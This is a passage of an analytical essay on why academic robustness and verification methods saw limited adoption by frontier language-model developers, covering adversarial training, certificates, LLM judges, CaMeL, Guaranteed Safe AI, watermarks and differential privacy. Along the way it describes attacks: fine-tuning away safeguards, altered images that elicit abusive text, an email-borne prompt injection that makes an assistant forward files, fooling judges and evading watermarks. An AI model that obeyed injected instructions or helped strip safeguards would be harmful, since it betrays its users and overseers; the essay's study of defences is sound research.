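- If the developer has published the model's weights, they can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards.

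Fine-tuning changes the model instead of its input. Research on image classifiers excluded this because, as Rando and colleagues observe, an attacker who can retrain a classifier can just make it inaccurate. Someone attacking a language model wants harmful information and may not care whether the model still does anything else well. Defences against fine-tuning are also harder to test, because the attack searches over the model's weights, which often outnumber its input values by about a thousand to one.

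This evidence supports the argument that mismatched threat models limited the use of certificates, which for prompts cover only a few changed or added tokens. The mismatch explains less about adversarial training, since a developer can remove the limit on how far an input may change and still repeatedly attack and retrain the model, as R2D2 did.

In other respects the academic threat model makes attackers too powerful. It usually assumes they know the whole network, whereas most people who attack a commercial chatbot can only send it prompts. Gilmer and colleagues mention that a website might ban an attacker after the first attempt. They also contrast the usual rules, under which a defence must withstand every later attack, with spam filtering, where both sides keep adapting. The operator of a hosted chatbot can likewise update its safeguards when a new attack appears.

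A developer that publishes weights can't do this, because it can't recall the copies. The academic assumptions about knowledge and timing are therefore realistic for open models. But attackers can also fine-tune these models, so a guarantee about small input changes is even less useful for them.

### Pictures sent to language models

Many language models also accept pictures, which do fit the norm-ball threat model. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the picture into numbers that the language model processes along with the text. Colour values can change gradually, so gradient search works as it does on an image classifier. In 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* used altered pictures to make open models of this kind produce abusive text.

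Commercial systems were also vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites a test in which attackers with no access to the model's internals used altered pictures to mislead Google's chatbot Bard, succeeding 22 per cent of the time when it described images. The paper also cites experiments on open models in which neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution improved robustness. The Bard result is from 2023 and is weak evidence about current products, but the experiments on open models give no reason to expect the weakness to disappear with scale.

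If the mismatch were the main obstacle, image-style adversarial training should work on language models that accept images. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested it on LLaVA, an open model whose language component has 7 billion weights. The attacker had full access to the model and could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Caption scores measure agreement with human-written captions, and higher is better.

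| Vision encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attacked | Questions right, no attack | Questions right, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (CLIP) | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| CLIP, hardened afterwards (FARE) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Hardened during pre-training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the language part | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

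The encoder in the last two rows was trained on a very large set of adversarially altered images and their captions. With it, the model kept most of its ordinary performance and much of that performance under attack. The hardened models also produced much less toxic text when given altered images with harmful prompts, though they had not been trained against jailbreaks.

Adversarial training of the language part failed with the standard encoder. The caption score on unaltered pictures dropped to 54.8, and both scores under attack were zero. So a developer may not be able to add robustness at the end with little work, and might have to build it into the encoder from the start. That is still less work than making the language model robust, because the encoder is much smaller.

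Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each picture before passing it to the standard model. This raised performance under attack to about the level of the hardened models, even when the attacker knew about the noise and planned for it. The method resembles randomized smoothing without the vote or the certificate. They do not claim that it would stop an attacker who adapts to every detail of the defence.

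It is not publicly known whether any frontier developer hardens its vision encoder in this way. If developers leave it out, the form of the input cannot be the reason, since the method suits images well and the academic results are encouraging.

Attackers' goals may be a better explanation. A user who hopes to extract a forbidden answer can upload any picture without disguising it. The research group FAR.AI describes a visible attack in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Written words in a picture can fool OpenAI's CLIP, the standard encoder in the table, and this takes no programming. Writing a word across a picture changes many pixels by far more than 8/255. Even someone who plants a picture on a website for other people's AI systems to read only has to make it look normal.

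The pixel ball therefore suits image inputs but covers only some attackers. A guard that checks the model's answer works against both visible and invisible changes, which makes it attractive even where adversarial training would help. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that defences often target particular attacks and may not work against others.

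### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, the attacker's goal can be clear even when the limits on the attacker are not. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise an email that contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the model forwards the files, which a program can check. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal is often this clear, but they think it is inherently difficult to construct a standard small problem for testing defences, because the attacker can write almost anything and may influence the model over many steps.

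There is a limit of sorts, but it concerns place instead of distance. The attacker controls the email and not the user's request. One could therefore require that the model take no action the user didn't authorise, whatever the email says:

a(u, d) ∈ A(u) for every document d

Here u is the user's request, a is the action the model takes and A(u) is the set of actions the request permits. The requirement is precise if someone can write down A(u), but a certificate for small changes to d would cover almost none of it.

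The lack of a small ball of perturbations is therefore an obstacle even when people agree on what counts as harm. It rules out the usual certificates, but developers have still trained models against prompt injections, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra.

Gilmer and colleagues also recommended looking beyond the model. For example, a designer could protect a voice assistant from hidden commands by making the device notify its owner whenever it receives a command. An email assistant could similarly ask the user before it sends files to a new address. This protects the user against injections in any wording, provided that the user reads the question, although it does not make the model more robust.

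### In defence of the ball

Researchers who used the ball knew it was a simplification. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, calls resistance to small changes a "necessary but not sufficient" form of robustness. Carlini and colleagues explain that a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, so the ball gives researchers a well-defined first problem. They add that searching for the worst case can reveal rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

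The logic holds for language models too, since an attacker who can write anything can also make a small change. But a model can improve on small changes without improving elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow and colleagues meant the ball in their 2014 paper as a toy problem whose solution would generalise, but that the best solutions did not seem to. Gilmer's digit experiment is an example. FAR.AI adds that robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another, so hardening a model within the ball could make it weaker outside.

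Rando and colleagues still see value in small problems. They say that defining similar ones for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length, would help researchers compare methods and understand failures. They want researchers to state whether their goal is scientific understanding or the security of a real system. A defence that works on a short prefix would be a scientific result, but a developer would need further evidence before relying on it.

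Another reply is that language models have the easier task, because a fixed rule may be easier to enforce than one that depends on context. A chatbot should withhold bomb-making instructions from everyone, whereas an image classifier must use the label "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that a user can split a harmful request into harmless questions and combine the answers. Some researchers look for signs of forbidden behaviour in the model's internal activity, but others have already bypassed such defences.

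The reply is still partly right. A ban on an output applies whatever the input, so a developer can check the answer and ignore how the prompt was constructed. Anthropic's classifiers used this approach, but the company also had to examine the prompt because of coded answers.

Text also has fewer dimensions than images. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini described the image problem as a cautionary tale. "No one is going to turn cats into guacamole", he said, but the failure pointed to a weakness in all machine learning, and some nine thousand papers had made very limited progress on it. After the talk, he agreed that text might be easier to defend because it has fewer dimensions. A prompt may have a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 tokens, which gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. A picture can have a million colour values, and changing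 each by at most 8/255 can produce up to 17¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, which is more than 10¹²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Carlini said he could find out within two days whether a defence for images works, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. Schwinn and colleagues describe one check that works for image classifiers but not for language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool the classifier by swapping in a different picture, so if a defence appears to survive such an attack, the test must be faulty. On language models, even unlimited attacks often fail unless people put a lot of work into them. A defence could therefore survive because it is good or because the attack was poor, and a developer deciding whether to use it could not easily tell which.

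## Do open-ended outputs explain it?

Even with a perfect search for attacks, a developer would still have to decide which of a chatbot's answers count as failures. For an image classifier, every label except the correct one is wrong. But a chatbot writes free text, and nobody has an exact definition of "harmful", "false" or "unhelpful" text. A proof, a certificate or an error probability always refers to a defined set of wrong outputs, so the argument is that the academic methods can't be applied exactly to chatbots.

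If open-ended outputs were the main obstacle, developers should have adopted guarantees wherever an output has only a few well-defined values. Several components around a language model have such outputs, which makes the argument testable.

### From "still a cat" to "no help with weapons"

A program can check whether an attack has changed a classifier's answer from "cat" just by comparing two labels. A person has already labelled the picture, so the program doesn't have to recognize cats itself.

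The requirement that the model never give a forbidden answer, f(x) ∉ H, is harder to check. If H contains all texts that give usable help in building a weapon, a program must decide for any text whether it gives such help. A list of forbidden phrases would be exact, but it would define a different set of texts from H.

One reason is that harm depends on context. A warning about which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed can protect one reader and teach another how to make the gas. The words are identical, so no test of the words alone can separate the two cases. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on mathematical safety guarantees, discusses a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. It points out that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline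 cases.

The same instructions can also be paraphrased in another language, as a story or as computer code, and all these versions belong to H.

Splitting a request causes a different kind of failure. If a user asks five innocent-looking questions, each answer may be acceptable on its own even if the five together are not. A checker could examine the whole conversation, but the user can open a second account or get one of the pieces from a textbook. Whether an answer is harmful then depends on what the user already has, so it cannot be determined from the model's output alone.

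The definition must also exclude some texts with harmful wording. Rando and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful text it contains. Any test based on wording would classify the output as harmful, but the user gains nothing because they already had the text.

Developers can replace H with a proxy that is easier to measure. Early research on jailbreaks, for example, searched answers for standard refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counted an attack as successful if it found none. This test wrongly counts a page of nonsense as a success, and it misses a harmful answer that begins "I'm sorry you had to wait, here are the instructions". Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. They also consider requiring that a model never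 give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs, which is difficult for current models.

Even a perfect definition of harm would not make a proof feasible, because the inputs are open-ended too. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens.

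### A second model as judge

The usual workaround is to have another language model judge the output. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes one or more texts and an evaluation context, such as instructions, criteria and examples, and returns a score, label or ranking. Researchers mostly assess judges by how well they agree with human ratings, but people make mistakes too. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts find it hard to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

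Let J be the set of all texts that a particular judge flags. If the judge runs without randomness, it is a fixed program, so "the output is not in J" is a precise property. A developer can guarantee this property for every prompt, without analysing the chatbot, by running the judge on each complete answer and withholding any that it flags.

A guarantee in the judge's terms is therefore easy to obtain, but its value depends on how closely J matches H. The system still shows users any harmful text the judge misses and withholds any harmless text it flags.

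Suppose the judge misses 2 per cent of harmful answers in a test. If an attacker can obtain 200 differently worded harmful answers, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge misses at least one with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. Real errors are not independent, but an attacker can also learn from each attempt, so the 2 per cent miss rate is a poor guide to a determined attacker's chance of success.

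Adding a second judge helps if the two make different mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that independent failure rates multiply, and mention that this could apply to sets of models that detect malicious inputs. If their failures were independent, two judges that each miss 2 per cent would together miss 0.04 per cent. But judges trained on similar text are likely to overlook the same answers, and an attacker will look for those.

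Rando and colleagues call it circular to use one language model to define harm for another. They also list practical problems. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers can also target the judge. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score because both models miss the same harmful answers.

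### When the answer is yes or no

Guard classifiers close the output question. Whatever text they read, they return "block" or "allow", and the certificate for a harmful prompt x takes the same form as for a picture:

g(x′) = "block" for every x′ in S(x)

where S(x) is the set of altered versions that the certificate covers. Kumar and colleagues computed certificates of this type for prompts with added tokens, and Chen and colleagues for a few changed tokens or a short added suffix. So free text does not prevent certification, as long as the developer certifies the guard instead of the chatbot.

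Such a certificate covers only requests that the guard already classifies as harmful, so its value depends on how sensibly people labelled the training examples.

Image classes such as "cat" have no formal definition either, yet labelled examples and the perturbation ball were enough to certify image classifiers. This weakens the argument from open-ended outputs. Researchers have labelled examples of text too, but no simple set that covers every rewording of a request. For certificates, then, much of the apparent problem with outputs is the same problem of mismatched threat models.

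A chatbot's own output can also be reduced to a closed question. Li, in *Certified Trustworthiness in the era of Large Language Models*, proposes a counterpart to the perturbation ball in which an attacker may add, remove or change up to ε per cent of the tokens in a detailed and explicit prompt, and the "attitude" of the model's response must stay the same. If attitude means helping or refusing, it has only two possible values.

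With ε = 5, an attacker could replace 10 tokens in a 200-token prompt. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose the positions and 10⁵⁰ ways to fill them. The best certificate in the study by Chen and colleagues covered about two changed tokens on average, though for much shorter requests. Li requires the original prompt to be detailed and explicit. This matters because changing one word of a short request can change the right response. Li leaves open whether models that do well on this test would also be more trustworthy in other ways.

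Guard models choose from a fixed set of labels, yet no frontier developer is known to rely on a certified one. Something other than open-ended outputs must therefore be limiting the use of certificates, most likely that they cover so few attacks.

Open-ended outputs explain even less about the limited use of adversarial training and Bayesian methods, which make no claim about every input. Adversarial training only needs a signal that is right most of the time, so a developer can use refusals as target answers and an imperfect judge to find failures. Bayesian methods work directly on multiple-choice questions, and semantic entropy extends measuring disagreement to free text. Yet developers did not adopt Bayesian methods for multiple-choice questions either. Open-ended outputs best explain the limited use of formal verification, because a proof needs an exact property.

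### Guarantees outside the network

Developers do use guarantees when someone can write down the property. In most of these cases, ordinary software enforces or checks the property, and nobody has to prove anything about the network.

A simple example is OpenAI's Structured Outputs, introduced in 2024. A customer supplies a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of each. While the model writes, a program blocks every token that could not continue a valid answer. OpenAI reported that, in its test, a model followed complex schemas 93 per cent of the time with training alone and 100 per cent of the time with this restriction added. The guarantee holds for any network weights, provided that the model finishes its answer and doesn't refuse. It covers only the form of the answer, so a date field will contain a date, but it may be the wrong date.

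**Machine-checked proofs and code.** A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. It rejects invalid steps, so the model that writes the proof can be unreliable. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People had first translated the problems into Lean. If they had mistranslated one, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

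The same division of labour works for software, where a model writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) gave formal specifications to general-purpose models, and the models produced verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27 per cent in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, and newer models probably do better.

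The remaining risk is that the specification is wrong. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification is easier to find when translating existing code into a safer programming language. The new program must do the same as the old one and must not contain certain kinds of security flaw. But then any other mistake in the old program becomes part of the specification.

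**Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks.** Amazon made this service generally available to its cloud customers in August 2025. It replaces the question of whether an answer is true with the question of whether it agrees with a given document, such as a company's leave policy. A language model first translates the document into logical rules, which a person can review. For example:

eligible ⇔ full-time AND at least 12 months of service

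When a chatbot tells an employee who started eight months ago that she is eligible, the service translates the exchange into the same variables, and a solver finds the contradiction.

Amazon advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99 per cent. The logical step is exact, so the errors come mainly from translating the text into logic. If the model misreads eight months as eight years, the solver's result will be wrong even though its reasoning is valid. The check also can't find mistakes in the policy itself or evaluate statements that the rules don't cover.

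**CaMeL.** Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, apply the same approach to agents, meaning models that take actions such as sending email. Their system, CaMeL, came from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes that other people can edit. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

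1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program: find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document, send it.
2. A separate language model reads the notes and returns the address. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy, for instance that a document may go only to people who already have access to it.

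An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step, because the program was complete before the notes were read. An attacker could still replace Bob's address, but the policy would block the email or require the user to confirm it.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. That is a modest loss for protection that doesn't depend on how an attack is worded. However, someone has to write the policies, and users who receive too many confirmation requests may approve them without reading. CaMeL also can't stop a hidden instruction from making a summary false if the user asked only for a summary. Google released CaMeL as research, so the release alone isn't evidence that any product uses it.

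Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both the CaMeL paper and the position paper by Rando and colleagues. The two papers are compatible because CaMeL does not depend on making the model robust. It treats the model as untrustworthy, and its precise claims are about actions and data instead.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend such guarantees from software to effects on the world. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and two people who helped to found the academic methods, Christian Szegedy (adversarial examples) and Clark Barrett (network verification). They use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for any approach that combines three components:

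- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

The world model is needed to prove claims about harm, because harm depends on the effects of a system's outputs. Without one, a verifier can only prove how outputs relate to inputs. It could prove that a controller never sets a valve above 80 per cent, but not that the tank won't overflow.

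The AI system itself may remain a black box. Steve Omohundro, one of the 17, describes a "gatekeeper" between the system and the world. The system has to submit a plan with a proof that the plan meets the specification, and the gatekeeper carries out the plan only after verifying the proof. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, so the gatekeeper can be a small program that people understand.

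Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (everything people might want, in all contexts). At level 2, a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. Model judges fit this level, as does the "constitution" behind Anthropic's guard classifiers. Level 3 has formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to express, much like CaMeL's policies. A general ban on "harm" would need at least level 4. Level 4 uses logical rules in which a neural network interprets concepts such as "person", so an error by that network can undermine a valid proof.

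They also propose specifications that are stricter than necessary, such as requiring that a system have no incentive to influence the outside world. A rule like this is easier to state than a definition of harm, but it forbids much of what people want from an assistant.

The guarantee can't be better than the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37 per cent. Reducing ε to 0.0001 raises it to 90 per cent.

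The paper's examples are proposals, and they become less formal as they get closer to what chatbots do. For code translation, the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one, which a computer can check, at least in simple cases. For a system that gives medical advice, the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. This states the goal, but most of the work of expressing it mathematically remains to be done.

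### Objections and replies

Nora Ammann, another of the 17, answered the critics in her post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She considered the most substantive critiques to be an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic.

Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to symbols, while the danger is in the physical world. Engineers have verified a Mars lander's software, but this did not prove that the lander would reach the ground intact. He doesn't expect anyone to build a good enough model of the most important threats soon. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating it in a human body, and in 2022 simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was a notable achievement. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Overrated* and compares the biology required to a thousand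 years of progress.

Ammann replies that a world model needs to be sound but doesn't need to be exact. If danger begins at 60 degrees, for example, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 is enough for a proof. Omohundro adds that the proposal never required a program to work out which DNA sequences are dangerous. A biosafety board could approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show that a synthesis machine makes nothing else.

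Both replies work when someone can draw a safe boundary in advance. Omohundro's list is a closed set, and experts do the hard part by deciding what goes on it. It is hard to see where such a boundary would lie for conversation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. For a chatbot, this set would include readers who misuse an answer. Either most useful answers would fail the test, or the model of people would have to leave some readers out and would no longer be sound. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could construct a sound model of human psychology.

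Dickson also doubts that the specifications can be written. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, so it is unclear what a proof that a chatbot never spreads misinformation would have to establish. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications are hard to write, but answer that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates differ. Dickson thinks that AI able to do the modelling and specification would arrive too late to help. Omohundro is more optimistic because AI systems have become much better at proving theorems, but that progress mostly helps the verifier, and Dickson's doubts are mainly about modelling and specification.

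Dickson and Martinez Suñe disagree partly because Dickson misread the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification itself may contain probabilities, so a system could come with a proven limit on its risk. This claim is more modest, but someone still has to define the event whose probability the proof limits.

The bluntest critic in the comments on Ammann's post, who had turned down co-authorship of the paper, called the programme "vaporware". This critic wrote that advocates describe well-understood closed domains that exclude natural language when they argue that the approach is feasible, but appeal to the dangers of current and near-future AI when they argue that it is needed. Another reader thought the "vaporware" label was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several test projects already had funding. Ammann claims only that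 the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will certainly work or that it covers all risks from AI.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. The plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

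In late 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI, and its *Funded projects* page now lists that part as cancelled. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership explained that it expected many of the relevant capabilities to arrive soon by default.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026 in a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and now aims to make society more resilient. It also moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for formal modelling and proof. The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write verified software, hardware designs and control systems while people check the specifications. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search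 for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully.

The thesis also discusses a practical problem Dickson had raised, that a customer who receives a proof about a remote system cannot easily tell whether it describes the system actually running. Ammann lists this among the programme's open challenges and suggests cryptographic methods as one possible solution.

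ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now starts its applications with cybersecurity, where specifications are comparatively easy to write. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that verified components can work there. ARIA's programme, due to end in late 2027, still includes work on systems that contain neural networks, such as controllers for power grids, but its immediate targets are much closer to verified software than to a chatbot proven to do no harm.

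## What the cases suggest about which academic work transfers

Compute cost, mismatched threat models and open-ended outputs each explain part of the low adoption, but none of them explains it for all four methods. Together they suggest five rules for which safety methods a frontier developer will take up:

1. The method is cheap at the point where the developer applies it.
2. It needs no formal specification.
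3. It keeps the model useful.
4. It works better as models grow.
5. It solves a problem the developer already has.

The four methods follow these rules to different degrees.

| Method | Cheap where applied | No formal specification | Keeps the model useful | Improves with scale | Existing problem | What survived in changed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | On pixels or embeddings, if used late; not on text | No, needs a perturbation ball | Some loss | Slowly on images; unknown on text | Jailbreaks, yes; tiny pixel changes, rarely | Training on hostile prompts |
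| Certified robustness | Sometimes, on a small guard | No | Some loss | No clear gain | Rarely | No documented use |
| Formal verification | No | No | Yes | No, gets harder | Rarely, in a chatbot | Exact checks outside the network |
| Bayesian uncertainty | Small adapters, yes; full ensembles, no | Yes | Mostly | No, the benefit shrinks | Overconfident answers, yes | Averaged reward models |

Adversarial training became the most widely used of the four methods, but only after developers stopped limiting attacks to inputs within a fixed distance of the original. Formal verification remained in use outside the neural network, where the property to be verified concerns a file format or a permission, as in CaMeL.

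Small Bayesian adapters don't fit the pattern. They take little compute, need no specification, roughly preserve accuracy and address a problem developers have, yet no frontier developer is known to use them. Temperature scaling is simpler and often does about as well. This seems to call for a sixth rule, that a method transfers only if no simpler one does nearly the same job.

These rules mostly fit the four methods, as expected, because they come from those methods. Other safety methods with known outcomes are a better test.

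### Preference-based training

In preference-based training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the better one a higher score r. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73 per cent. Nobody has to define a good answer, as long as people can usually recognise the better of two.

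Delaney and colleagues note that the method began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful. It therefore supports the rules about specifications, usefulness and existing problems. It fits the rule about cost less well because human ratings are expensive, though developers paid for them because customers could see the benefit. It fits the rule about scale least well, since people find it harder to judge answers as models become more capable.

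Preference-based training is also a weak example of academic work moving into industry. Paul Christiano and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind, published the best-known early version in 2017, so the developers did not have to adopt it from outside.

### Text watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which a program can detect later. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe Google DeepMind's version, SynthID-Text. It chooses each token in a knockout tournament. A single round works like this:

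1. The program draws two candidates from the model's own probabilities for the next token.
2. A secret key and the preceding four tokens determine a random score of 0 or 1 for each candidate.
3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and chance decides a tie.

Suppose the model gives "large" a probability of 60 per cent and "big" 40 per cent. Both candidates are "large" 36 per cent of the time, and the two differ 48 per cent of the time. "Large" wins half of the mixed pairs on average, so its total probability is 36 + 24 = 60 per cent, the same as before.

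However, the scores do change. The winner of a mixed pair has an average score of 0.75 instead of 0.5, which raises the overall average to 0.62. Over 200 tokens that each offer such a choice, that average is more than three standard deviations above the 0.5 expected of ordinary text. If the model is certain of the next token, there is no signal to detect because there is no choice to make.

Dathathri and colleagues explain that production systems had not used text watermarks because of strict requirements for quality, detection and computation. They designed SynthID-Text to meet these requirements. It needs no retraining, and the detector does not have to run the language model. It also works with speculative sampling, a common way to speed up a large model by letting a small one propose the next few tokens. A live test with nearly 20 million responses from Google's chatbot Gemini found no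 loss of quality, and Google added the watermark to Gemini. Pushmeet Kohli, one of the paper's authors, told Axios in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) that a sophisticated method is no use if it can't work at the scale of real deployment.

OpenAI, by contrast, decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text in 2024, after almost 30 per cent of users in a company survey said they would use the service less if it did so, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026). A watermark mostly helps teachers, editors and readers who want to know where a text came from, while OpenAI risked losing business by adding one.

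The European Union's AI Act changed that. Since 2 August 2026, its Article 50 has required developers to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect, with a transition period until 2 December for systems already on the market. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives compliance with the Act as the reason for watermarking future Claude models. On 5 October, OpenAI gave the same reason for extending its marking of images and audio to text in the EU (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). Outside the EU, developers who build on OpenAI's models can choose to turn the watermark on, but it is off by default. This suggests that the law prompted the companies to adopt text watermarking, though OpenAI's method, textGrain, is also new.

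Watermarking therefore supports the rules about cost and usefulness, and it shows that a law can make developers responsible for a problem that would otherwise fall on other people. It does not support the rule against formal specifications, because the researchers defined exactly what it means for a watermark to leave the model's probabilities unchanged. It also does not improve with scale. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, which leaves less room for a watermark signal.

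Adoption also does not mean that the method resists attackers. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms lowered the detection rate from about 92 to 17 per cent, so anyone who wants to hide a text's origin can probably do so easily.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can influence the finished model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

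P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Google used it to train VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion weights. The report *VaultGemma* (2025), by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, gives ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, adding one such sequence to the training data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ.

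Each training update takes four steps:

1. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
2. Shorten any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, so that no example has too much influence.
3. Add up the gradients and add random noise to the total.
4. Update the weights.

Differentially private training takes so much compute because of the noise it adds. In VaultGemma's training, the noise for each weight had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the maximum gradient length allowed per example. Over a billion weights, the noise has a total length of about 19,400 times that maximum. The gradients from a batch of 1,000 examples can add up to at most 1,000 times the maximum, so the noise in each update would be at least 19 times as large as the signal. Google used batches of about 518,000 examples, which over 100,000 updates comes to 53 trillion tokens, about four times the size of the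 dataset.

In the post announcing VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would use without privacy. They say the result performs roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

| Model | School science (ARC-Easy) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 51.8% | 39.1% | 11.2% |
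| Gemma 3, 1 billion, no privacy guarantee | 71.3% | 61.0% | 39.8% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, no privacy guarantee | 51.1% | 47.9% | 6.0% |

Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably has other causes, since VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also ranks VaultGemma between Gemma 3 and GPT-2 for factual accuracy. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2 per cent, compared with 51.9 for Gemma 3 and 27.7 for GPT-2.

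The guarantee brought a measurable benefit. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. Google found no memorised passages in VaultGemma but some in every other Gemma model. However, changes in architecture and training had already reduced the memorisation rate from one generation of Gemma to the next. A developer that only wants less memorisation can therefore get some of it without differential privacy.

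Repeated text also weakens the guarantee. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the general bound grows from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which rules out very little.

VaultGemma counts as a use of differential privacy in a small open model, but no frontier developer is known to have trained a flagship model this way. That supports the rules about cost and usefulness. Differential privacy, like watermarking, has an exact specification, so difficulty in specifying it does not explain its limited use. Sinha and McKenna believe further research can narrow the performance gap between models trained with and without it.

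### Small networks in aviation

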